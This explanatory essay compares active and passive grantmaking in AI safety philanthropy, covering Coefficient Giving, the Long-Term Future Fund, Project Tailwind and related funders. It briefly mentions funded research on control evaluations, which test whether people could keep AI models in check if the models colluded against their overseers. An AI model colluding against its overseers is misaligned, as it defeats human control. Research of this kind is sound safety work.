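# Active grantmaking: when funders start the projects they want to see

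## What active grantmaking is and how it is done

In active grantmaking, the funder looks for, shapes or creates the projects it pays for. In passive grantmaking, other people devise projects and submit proposals, and the funder chooses among them. Foundations in global health, drug policy and tobacco control were already doing active grantmaking in the early 2010s. How much of it to do is now an open question in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, because one philanthropic funder there gives far more than any other and has been multiplying its giving.

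### The funders

That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that, by the time it changed its name, it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (the people, organisations and training that a field needs to grow) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. They were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

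EA Funds is much smaller. It grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It runs several funds that pool donations and have specialists choose the grants. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), opened in 2017 and made small grants totalling just under $35 million to individuals and young projects. In August 2026 its managers stepped back and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team and covers many of the same areas.

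### From open call to new organisation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described a spectrum from passive to active funding in *Challenges of Passive Funding* (2013). A passive funder reviews other people's proposals, ideas and arguments and picks which to fund. An active funder helps develop a strategy, or leads that work, and then finds partners to "implement" it, so to some degree it helps manage the organisations it funds. At the time, Karnofsky was talking to large charities and foundations for GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, and had found that charities seldom had a finished proposal ready for any funder who asked.

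This definition covers both where a project comes from and how closely the funder supervises it, which can vary independently. A foundation may recruit a founder for its own idea and then leave her alone, or it may accept an unsolicited proposal and interfere every month. A more exact way to describe a grant is to ask who had the idea, who wrote the plan and who runs the work.

In an open call, an invitation, either open-ended or with a deadline, to apply with any project within a broad scope, the applicant does all of these things. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), an outgoing LTFF manager valued the fund as a well-known place where people with promising early projects could apply at any time and without an introduction. The Transformative AI Fund keeps that arrangement, with grants typically below $150,000. The funder still sets the scope (the new fund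 takes biosecurity projects only where they concern AI), and its staff may bargain over the applicant's plan, asking for a smaller budget or a different first hire, or holding back half the money until the project reaches a milestone.

In a request for proposals (RFP), the funder chooses the topic, and applicants design and run the projects. For example, Open Philanthropy called for technical AI safety research in early 2025, expecting to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas drawn up by staff and their technical advisers. Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund eight of them, including control evaluations, which test whether people could keep AI models in check even if the models worked together against their overseers. Three other areas faced a high bar,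 including wholly new ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend when those systems are far more capable than humans. Work outside the list could also be funded, at a lower priority. Open Philanthropy added that the list favored areas its grant evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking by importance.

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. If staff wanted to proceed, they asked for research plans, an organisational structure, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call would probably be enough, while a larger grant needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and it paid only after legal due diligence. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million, and applicants who wanted to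 start a new research organisation had to meet a higher standard than others.

In direct outreach, a grantmaker writes to a particular researcher or organisation instead of relying on a public notice. She describes what she would like to see and asks for a proposal. The idea may come from either side or take shape as they talk. The recipient then writes the plan and runs the project. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders.

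Conversations of this kind can quickly lead to a grant. In 2026, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Where such a grant belongs on the spectrum depends on who first thought of the institute, which public lists of grants rarely show.

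A funder can also press an organisation it already supports to propose a bigger plan. The grantee has already chosen its line of work, and it writes and carries out the new plan, but the push to grow comes from the funder. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider what they would do with more money, including larger computing budgets and higher salaries. By its account, its grantmakers did this in 2026 with Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI models under control, and Epoch AI, which gathers and publishes data on AI progress. They recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch, which was more than double what Coefficient Giving had given Epoch in the previous four years.

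In a more active form of grantmaking, the funder has an idea for a project that does not exist and looks for someone to lead it. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, uses "active grantmaking" for this practice in particular. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (Muehlhauser, 2025) describes how staff first scope a project or organisation that would fill a critical gap, then headhunt a suitable founder and persuade them to take the money and build it. The founder reshapes the project around their own strengths and view of the strategy, and runs it.

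Most of the work in active grantmaking is recruiting people to run the projects. Muehlhauser wrote the post to advertise for a recruiter who would help programme staff find founders, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. Coefficient Giving has since added a public call for founders, Project Tailwind. *Project ideas / active grantmaking ideas I collected* is a more modest attempt by people around EA Funds. It lists possible projects, and readers are invited to name anyone who could carry them out if EA Funds paid.

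At the far end of the spectrum, the funder helps create an organisation and then helps govern it. Karnofsky's main example was the Gates Foundation, which he called integral to the creation of many of its major grantees. He named the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, the Innovative Vector Control Consortium (vectors are insects and other animals that carry disease), the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics, the PATH Malaria Vaccine Initiative and GAVI, which brings vaccines to children in poor countries. Cynthia Lewis, of the foundation's tobacco initiative, told him that a grantmaker entering a new area may have to create the partner organisations it needs. She gave the example of an anti-tobacco group whose team a programme officer at another foundation had largely recruited. Lewis also described much of her own work as hands-off support for strong organisations, so one grantmaker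 may work at several points on the spectrum in the same year.

The vaccine alliance Gavi is an example of what creating an organisation involves. In 1999 the Gates Foundation pledged $750 million over five years, which Gavi describes as the seed money for its launch. The foundation also holds a permanent seat on Gavi's board and helps gather the data that the alliance uses to make decisions about vaccine markets.

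The Gates Foundation, which committed $750 million, was one of several founders of GAVI. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* traces the alliance to a conference in Bellagio, Italy, in March 1999, where 34 participants set up a provisional board. Rockefeller immediately made $500,000 available so that a secretariat could start work. Gómez and Atun (2013), in *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance*, also attribute GAVI to a diverse coalition of governments and non-state bodies, and contrast it with the World Bank, which governments created by themselves.

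After GAVI was founded, it gave out money fairly passively. Its founding chief executive, Tore Godal, recalled for its twentieth anniversary that the five people who ran it for the first couple of years invited countries to submit proposals, which an independent committee then assessed.

A funder can go further still and do the work with its own staff. Karnofsky quotes guidance from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies that lists this as one way to manage money for an advocacy campaign, alongside backing a grantee that already leads the campaign and hiring a third party to manage a new one.

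### One project by two routes

Muehlhauser's list of gaps in AI safety includes a more robust system for tracking and reporting incidents. He notes that some of the gaps on the list see some activity, but far less than he wants. Suppose a new office collects confidential reports when an AI system causes harm or nearly does, looks for patterns and publishes warnings. In this example, a former air-accident investigator will run the office and a foundation will pay $400,000 for its first year. The grant could come about through the approach at either end of the spectrum.

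On the passive route, the investigator starts alone. She notices that AI companies have nothing like the confidential reporting she knew in aviation. She spends her evenings working out what should count as an incident, why a company would admit to one, and who should be allowed to read the reports. She asks two companies whether they would take part, finds an engineer to build the database, and draws up a budget. The foundation first hears of her when she applies to its open call.

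A programme officer reads the application and interviews her. He rings her referees and asks an outside expert whether companies would really report. He thinks the plan is too broad for a first year and suggests that she begin with AI agents that write and run software, where incidents are frequent and easier to reconstruct. She revises the plan, and he writes a recommendation. A colleague approves it, the foundation's lawyers check that her new charity can receive the money, and the first payment goes out.

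In active grantmaking, the programme officer starts the process. While comparing AI with other hazardous industries, he notices that nobody collects AI incident reports properly. He spends several weeks asking companies and regulators whether the gap is real and why nobody has filled it. He then writes three pages on what an office to collect the reports would do, what it would cost and what sort of person could lead it. The foundation has paid him to do most of the work that the investigator did in her evenings.

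Next he has to find a founder, a step the passive route didn't require because the applicant had put herself forward. He collects thirty names and speaks to a dozen people, including the investigator, who has a steady job and has never considered working on AI. Persuading her takes two months. She wants to know how long the money will last and how far she may depart from his three-page plan. He lets her change a lot. He had imagined a public database, but she drops it because, in her experience, people stop reporting when they expect to read about themselves. She rewrites the plan around confidential reports. He introduces her to an engineer and to a lawyer who can register the charity, and he settles the budget with her.

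The foundation must still assess the proposal. The officer contacts references, a colleague has to approve the grant, and the lawyers make their usual checks. But the officer helped write the plan, so the colleague is the first person at the foundation to review it without having worked on it. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

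Whichever route led to the grant, the investigator hires the staff and signs agreements with the companies after the first payment. If the foundation followed the GAVI pattern, it would also take over some of that work. It would hold a seat on the office's board, and its analysts would help decide which incidents deserve a warning.

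## The case for funders starting projects themselves

Supporters of active grantmaking think that many of the projects a field most needs never reach a passive funder at all.

### Missing proposals

Karnofsky came to this view even though he had wanted to be as passive as possible. When GiveWell Labs started, he and his colleagues asked large charities and foundations for their best unfunded projects. Gavi and the global health organisation PATH preferred unrestricted money, so that they could respond to opportunities as they arose. Two nutrition charities broadly outlined many possible projects and asked which ones interested him. None had a detailed plan ready, because large organisations wrote such plans for a particular funder, often with that funder's help.

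Foundations had more specific plans, but it was often unclear whether those plans needed more money. GiveWell Labs learned from the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, that its projects were rarely both ready to start and short of money.

A passive funder can't judge an idea without a detailed plan, but a charity is unlikely to write one until a funder shows interest. Asking for a plan already shows interest, so the funder needs a rough sense of what it wants before it has a plan to read.

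Karnofsky explained the problem by contrasting charities with businesses. A company raises capital from investors but earns its revenue from customers. If investors turn it down, it can sometimes start small, win some customers and return with stronger results. A charity usually has no customers. Funders supply the money to start and also make the final judgment on whether the project succeeded. Anyone thinking of founding a charity therefore has to guess what funders would like, and an idea that seems to interest none of them may never be written up.

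He had seen two such ideas surface after GiveWell published a post on meta-research, the study of how research is done and how to improve it. A professor who had talked to GiveWell about the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, read the post and asked whether GiveWell would like a proposal for a new meta-research group. The professor had long wanted to write one but knew of no funder likely to be interested. The other idea came from Dario Amodei, then an academic and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had considered trying to improve academia, and GiveWell's interest, which came with no promise of money, spurred him to turn his observations into a strategy. That interest also helped bring about Vannevar, a group of scientists who wanted to make research more efficient and collaborative.

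In both cases, GiveWell only had to say what interested it. It did not design the projects or recruit anyone to run them, so the examples are better evidence for RFPs than for headhunting. They also don't show that the ideas were good, since Karnofsky offered them as illustrations and was not considering either group for a grant. He concluded that a field may need money even if a funder finds few shovel-ready projects there, meaning projects planned and staffed well enough to start as soon as money arrives.

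Open Philanthropy later ran into the same shortage in technical AI safety. Some months before its 2025 request for proposals, Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, wrote that his team had looked for opportunities it was missing and was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found. He also conceded that a lack of grantmakers had held back the team's funding for a year or two, and a team that short of staff may overlook good projects. His remedy was to hire more people and invite applications.

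Inviting applications is a large part of a grantmaker's work. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving, who spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals. He writes requests for proposals, pitches research agendas to promising scientists and steers applicants towards more ambitious plans.

Even so, some work that funders want attracts nobody suitable. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser wrote that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. His examples included software to stop thieves from copying AI models, technology to verify international AI treaties, and policy work in countries the field has neglected. By May 2026 his team had closed an RFP so that staff could work on creating new grantees. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked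 on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) explained that many critical gaps had still drawn no good applications. He named a credible scorecard of AI companies as one of dozens of projects that somebody should start. This is better evidence for headhunting than Karnofsky's two examples, because the gaps persisted while a large funder was openly inviting proposals. But it rests on that funder's own judgement of which gaps are critical and which applications are good.

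### Three jobs in one application

One explanation for these gaps is that an applicant has to see what the field lacks, design a project that would supply it, and be the right person to run it. Few people meet all three requirements. The grantmaker also has to judge the idea and the person together, and may turn down a good idea because the applicant has never managed anyone.

The air-accident investigator who applied to the open call had all three skills. Suppose instead that an engineer at an AI company sees near misses every week and knows which reports an incident office should collect, but would hate to run one. An experienced manager would run the office well but has never heard of the problem. Neither applies, so the foundation never learns that together they could have done the job.

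The remedy is to separate the job of finding a gap and planning how to fill it from the job of carrying out the plan. One or more people can do the finding and planning, and the funder then only has to decide whether a particular candidate can carry out the plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, does this with freelance contributors. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) began as a collection of proposals for things that America needs to prepare for advanced AI but won't build fast enough by default. In January 2026 IFP opened the collection to outside pitches, with no deadline, and allowed people to submit more than one. Contributors don't have to want to lead the projects they propose. If IFP selects an idea, it helps to work out a plan, publishes it, introduces the author to philanthropic funders and helps look for someone to lead the project.

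IFP pays writers $10,000 for a published proposal. It also offers $1,000 for a new idea that it publishes, and the same for a successful referral. People who want to found or join a project but have no idea of their own can sign up to a talent database. In 2013, Karnofsky hoped that funders would publish the proposals they turned down, to build up a stock of ready-made plans that others could use. IFP is building a similar stock from plans it likes.

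Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, treats the same work as a full-time job. Its chief executive, Evan Miyazono, wants to employ "field strategists" who look for problems that no existing organisation is responsible for and define them clearly enough for the right person to take them on. Atlas also keeps an AI Resilience Gap Map, which Miyazono discusses with the podcast host Jacob Haimes in *Mapping Civilization's Resilience Gaps w/ Dr. Evan Miyazono*.

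Neither model requires the funder to think of the project. A think tank, a salaried strategist or a member of the public can do that, so the argument from bundled skills is only an argument against leaving everything to the applicant. Funders do have some advantages in finding gaps. Muehlhauser points out that Coefficient Giving's staff see private information about grantees and have watched the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015. Hazell, who worked there for two and a half years, found that spending even a week on an area nobody had properly examined could reveal exciting opportunities.

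Separating the jobs also means someone has to adopt another person's plan. A reader who had done some incubator work, helping other people start organisations, told Muehlhauser that it is usually more effective to found one thing yourself than to get others to found two. The reader wrote that a vision is hard to convey, and that anyone talented enough to carry it out is probably busy with something as good. Muehlhauser's method partly allows for this, since he expects founders to reshape the project around their strengths.

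### Finding founders

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that its staff's work now includes helping to start missing organisations. It said that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find "philanthropic founders", people with an entrepreneur's drive who will build what markets won't provide. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with older industries whose failures can do serious harm. Aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and disease surveillance, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. AI had nothing like this until recently, and Coefficient Giving believes that no one has yet taken responsibility for some basic problems.

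Anyone can answer Tailwind's public call, but Coefficient Giving is also searching for founders itself. It has set up a talent scout programme, pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders, and is approaching more candidates directly. It is also working with partner organisations to hold workshops and pitch days, where would-be founders present their ideas.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of funding:

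| Funding | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch an organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | No set period | Start with an exceptional team, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

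The pre-seed money partly solves the problem of bundled skills, because a capable person can get paid without a finished plan or a registered organisation. If one of her ideas does well in the first three months, she can apply for seed funding immediately.

Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see, but founders may propose others. Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have strong opinions about how to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and it wants to hear them. It also advises candidates to talk to people already working on the problem, because a new team inside an existing organisation may turn out to be a better option. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, though especially strong ones may go straight to the meeting. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly and pay soon afterwards. It automatically discards submissions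 that aren't directly relevant to catastrophic AI risk or that its systems flag as written by AI, and it doesn't promise everyone a reply.

Tailwind is three months old, too young for its organisations to have shown what they can do. The shortage of founders it is meant to relieve is also hard to demonstrate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field and found no solid evidence that it has too few founders. It also identified no incubator that had reported a shortage. AI safety might have enough potential founders but too little support for them.

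*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives reasons why capable people might not come forward to start organisations. Researchers have more status in the field than managers, so a researcher who founds an organisation takes on risk and responsibility for little reward. Incubators and funders look for credibility, which people usually gain through research fellowships. These fellowships often accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and they select for research skill, which has little to do with skill at running an organisation.

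If this is right, suitable founders exist but don't apply, so a funder has to look for them. The Transformative AI Fund responds to the same shortage with an open call for small, early projects. Muehlhauser prefers to search. He reports that much of his team's success in creating grantees has come from people outside its networks who went on to build large organisations. He doesn't name them, and Hazell says that many of the most impressive results he knows of are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't check much of this record.

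### New money

The need for new organisations may soon become more urgent, because AI companies have made their founders and employees very rich, and many of them intend to give away much of their wealth. Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, roughly estimated the sums involved in May 2026.

In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) added up three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, then valued at $850 billion, was worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $90 billion if they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion. Anthropic employees had perhaps another $60 billion in accounts reserved for charity. If 10% of this $370 billion were given away each year, annual giving would be $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value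 and the rate rose to 15%, it would be around $100 billion.

Americans already give about $600 billion a year, and Ransohoff thinks charities as a whole could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble. These particular donors may have a harder time finding $50 billion worth of work that appeals to them. That sum would pay for 67 funders the size of Coefficient Giving, or 5,000 think tanks the size of IFP.

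A field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money its organisations can put to good use in a given period, tends to grow slowly. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has one of the simplest models of any charity, but it estimates that it could use only about $1 billion over the next 12 months. Because it pays people through their mobile phones, it secured investment this year for a supply chain that can provide many more phones (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

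Coefficient Giving reasons that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire, expand and plan. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and passed $150 million by September 2026. One grantee, Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, received $50 million for two years and will use part of it to incubate new organisations.

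Some of the expected wealth has since become easier to measure. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pollard put the founders' pledge at $112 billion, which implies that they own about 9% of the company. That is less than Ransohoff assumed, but the company is worth far more than it was in May. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund that Ransohoff's sum did not include. But Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, $90 billion below Ransohoff's figure.

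Little of this is cash yet, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In *The Absorption Problem* (2026), Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, doubts that donors will give $50 billion a year. He points out that the very rich have so far given about 1.2% of their wealth a year, which would be only $4.4 billion a year from Ransohoff's $370 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, since more than half of the $370 billion already belongs to a nonprofit foundation. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (2026), Hughes-Smith is also wary of Ransohoff's numbers, because of the record of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth.

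Charities connected with effective altruism made plans for the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but received very little of it before the company collapsed. *what if the third wave is a puddle* (2026) recalls this episode, warns that charities which hire for money that never comes will have to lay people off, and recommends reversible plans. A pre-seed grant fits this advice fairly well, since it runs out within 18 months. Launching a project on the scale of Resolution, a new research organisation to which Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million, would be much harder to undo.

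Early money could also go to organisations that already exist. One reader told Muehlhauser that five of them, including the AI testing groups METR and Apollo, could use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that some groups could spend more, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and that others were waiting because his staff had no time to look into them.

That lack of time complicates the argument for starting new organisations now. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. Muehlhauser says that creating a grantee takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than renewing a grant or assessing an application. If the new money arrives quickly, the field will need more organisations to spend it, but grantmakers recruiting founders will have less time to give it out.

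## The case for open applications and against funder-set agendas

A grantmaker who recruits founders is betting that she can tell what a field needs. People who prefer open applications doubt this and worry about what happens to the field if she is wrong.

### Who knows the work

Karnofsky accepted that funders should state their interests, but he still wanted to be as passive as he could. He argued that a good partner organisation should design the strategy because it generally knows its field and surroundings better than a funder does. He also expected a project to go better when the people running it fully believed in the plan than when they were carrying out a funder's wishes.

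The incident-reporting example shows how the two reasons connect. The programme officer wanted a public database, and the investigator knew from aviation why it would fail. She could tell him so because she had a steady job and didn't need his money, whereas a founder more anxious for funding might have built the database.

Applying is a small sign of commitment. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public, one manager was reluctant to fund people who hadn't applied. The form was short, so he thought it was a bad sign if someone wouldn't fill it in even after a prompt.

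Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF until it closed, believes that full-time grantmaking widens the gap in knowledge. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he argues that full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work. They rarely understand an area deeply unless they spent many years in it beforehand, so they find it hard to back a promising idea that others miss or look down on. Past commitments also make it hard for them to change direction. The LTFF therefore relied mostly on people who did research, policy work or organisation-building for a living and made grants on the side.

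Parikh's argument is about who should make grants, and it applies both to funders who take open applications and to those who start projects, since a shallow grantmaker can misjudge an application as easily as design a bad project. But a bad project can do more harm, because a founder who adopts the funder's plan may lose years to it, while an applicant whom one funder misjudges can try another.

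Active funders can reply that they let founders rewrite the plan, as Muehlhauser does. Karnofsky also raised the possibility that people who like devising strategy may be drawn to foundations, because foundations decide which strategies get money. The best strategists might then be on the funder's staff. This argument is partly circular, because strategists would have less reason to join foundations if foundations left strategy to their grantees.

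### Ideas nobody asked for

A funder can't recruit a founder for an idea it hasn't thought of. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, made this argument when EA Funds launched the fund. He accepts that starting from a funder's view of what should exist works well for ideas somebody already knows about, but he expects "a meaningful share" of his fund's best grants to be for projects it would not have known to ask for.

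The fund's grants rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Lundin thinks small grants can increase the number of founders, because whether people try to start something depends partly on what they would have to risk. Most would have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. More of them will do so if early money comes reliably and soon. If it comes late, they may settle for a PhD or a secure post. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, and many large funders don't make grants that small. Project Tailwind searches for founders, whereas Lundin wants to reduce the risk of founding so that more people volunteer.

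Lundin expects most of the grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. If so, a funder's own list of projects is a good guide only if it happens to include the rare successes. An open call lets the fund try many ideas cheaply, but its starting budget of about $1 million is enough for only 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. The fund has promised its first quarterly report by the end of 2026, so his expectation about unrequested ideas is still a forecast.

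Active funders reply that some work is never proposed, however long applications stay open. The LTFF had this problem with pandemics, which it named alongside AI as a main concern. Adam Gleave, one of its managers, said in 2020 that he was about equally keen on further work in both areas. A reader who reviewed the fund's past grants found only five on pandemics, worth $114,000 in all, and about 19 times as much money for AI. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, said an important reason was the small number of applications on pandemics. The reader replied that few people in effective altruism worked on biosecurity, and that the big biosecurity centres were unlikely to apply to the LTFF.

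More applications might not have been enough. Gleave said the fund had accepted relatively few of the biosecurity proposals it received, many of which aimed to raise awareness in a general way. To get better proposals, a funder would have had to find people who could write them.

### What happened when the LTFF opened its door

The LTFF provides the best available test of open applications in AI safety. Asya Bergal became its chair in February 2021 and replaced its three funding rounds a year with a form that anyone could submit at any time. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) gives figures for the years before and after the change. The last two rows of the table below are derived from those figures.

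| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Grants as a share of applications | 16% | 30% |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

The fund made nearly eight times as many grants, and it funded a larger share of applicants than before. This may be partly because far more money was available in effective altruism before FTX collapsed in November 2022.

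Bergal's best guess was that the open application considerably increased the fund's impact by bringing in projects that funders with deadlines or narrower interests would have missed. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a fund manager who also made grants at Open Philanthropy, evidently Bergal herself, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no open application for AI safety research.

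Bergal singled out seven grantees:

- Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events
- AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research
- Robert Miles, who explains AI risk on YouTube
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise
- the AI researchers David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy
- SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors

The last of these, now called MATS, has become one of the field's main training programmes and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) includes MATS among its examples of successful philanthropy, so the field's largest funder and a small fund with an open form both backed it. Bergal chose the seven projects herself from several hundred grants, and some might have found money elsewhere. Her list is evidence that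 an open fund can find good projects, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

The applications were also useful to active funders. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, and reading the applications taught her what people in the field wanted to do. Because of her time at the LTFF, she pushed her Open Philanthropy team to move faster and look into some areas sooner.

But the fund could not keep up. Its managers generally gave it three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Under the old system, managers could set aside a busy stretch for each round, but now every application had its own deadline. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited very long. FTX's collapse then sent more applicants to the fund and made each decision harder. Bergal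 apologised to applicants for the fund's unreliability. By default, one manager assessed each application and the chair reviewed it. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

One critic in Zhang's thread pointed out that the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks on its website and said that, as they understood it, people sometimes had to send several emails to learn what was happening. An experienced fundraiser replied that two months was probably faster than 80% of institutional funders. But if Lundin is right that early money has to come soon, slow answers do more damage at a fund like this one.

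The overload also affected who got the money. A former manager commented on Bergal's post that managers short of time relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant. The fund found it easy to support people from effective altruism and nearby communities, and was much less likely to spot a promising stranger. New organisations with large budgets also lost out, because they took longer to assess than individuals. The former manager had left for lack of time, and decided not to return partly because the money moved mainly within existing social circles.

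Most of the top applicants came from those circles too. When a manager looked at about 200 of them in 2023, between 50% and 60% had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, and another 10% to 15% through training programmes connected with that community or with AI safety. Anyone could apply, but people outside these circles had to learn that the fund existed and then get a busy manager to take them seriously.

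The insiders disagreed about the solution. The former manager wanted full-time staff, even if they had less expertise. Bergal had tried hiring people she thought were weaker and found that they took up more of her time, because she couldn't trust their summaries and felt she had to read the applications herself. Parikh still prefers practitioners who make grants part-time, although he concedes that dedicated staff are better at processing small grants. EA Funds has given the Transformative AI Fund a full-time team.

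The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had once hoped to do active grantmaking as well. In the fund's 2020 answers, a manager said he was most excited about posting project ideas and approaching people who might carry them out. Vollmer wanted the fund to "proactively seed" new projects, and suggested $15 million a year by 2025 as a plausible goal for its grants. Both said they lacked the grantmaking time. Applications then rose fourfold, and by September 2023 a new manager wrote that the fund did little if any active solicitation. The LTFF's open call seems to have used up the time that active grantmaking needed, even though open calls are often thought to require the least work from a funder.

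By 2026 other funders had set up large programmes, and the LTFF's managers had other work they thought more valuable. Parikh also described legal friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The grants that excited him most were often unusual, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, and these created the most legal work and risk. Over time he adjusted what he would consider to fit what the centre could handle. So although the fund would look at any idea at any time, it still had limits that its applicants had no part in setting.

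### How a funder's agenda becomes a field's

Those limits came from lawyers and administrators. Critics of active grantmaking worry more about a funder-driven agenda, in which a field works on what its funders want instead of what its practitioners judge best, even if no one orders it to.

Funder-set agendas can change what applicants propose. Karnofsky was pleased that a funder's stated interest could prompt a professor to share an idea he had kept to himself for years. The same incentive affects a researcher who believes that the best topic is missing from the funder's list. She can argue for that topic and risk getting no grant, or describe her work in the funder's terms and gradually change it to match that description.

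Applicants adapt even to their guesses about what funders want. In the 2020 question thread, the founder of a small organisation said he had built it to be efficient at a small size. If he had built something that worked best when large, he would have had to trust that a large funder would later want it, and he could see only one such funder. Another funder of AI safety work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, regularly changes its evaluators so that applicants can't tailor proposals to the evaluators' tastes. An LTFF manager admitted in 2023 that his own fund's openness about its thinking probably made tailoring easier.

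If one foundation pays most of an organisation's salaries, the staff can see the risk in criticising its strategy, even if nobody warns them. The foundation then hears less criticism and mistakes the silence for agreement. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had reasons to worry about its independence from Open Philanthropy. Its chair worked there, and its managers sometimes relied on Open Philanthropy's evaluations to save time. The fund was switching from direct Open Philanthropy grants to an arrangement in which Open Philanthropy matched other people's donations, and one manager planned to rely less on Open Philanthropy's judgement.

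Another problem with active grantmaking is that the person who judges the project also helped create it. A programme officer loses nothing by turning down a stranger's proposal. But if he chose the gap to fill, drafted the plan and spent two months persuading the founder, he has a stake in the project when it comes up for renewal. If the project disappoints, he can blame the founder before questioning his own idea.

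Active funders can answer that every funder has an agenda, and that people can at least argue with a published list. The LTFF's managers scored each proposal from −5 to +5, and in 2020 a proposal needed an average of 2.5 to get funded. Applicants could not see the preferences behind those scores as easily as they can read an RFP. Because scores were averaged, one very enthusiastic manager could get a proposal funded even if the others were lukewarm. This gave odd ideas a chance, but the safeguard weakened once a single manager assessed most applications. To avoid having an officer judge his own project, a foundation could give the renewal decision to a colleague who had no part in starting it. That would take more staff time, which active grantmaking already uses heavily.

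### A fellowship in Washington

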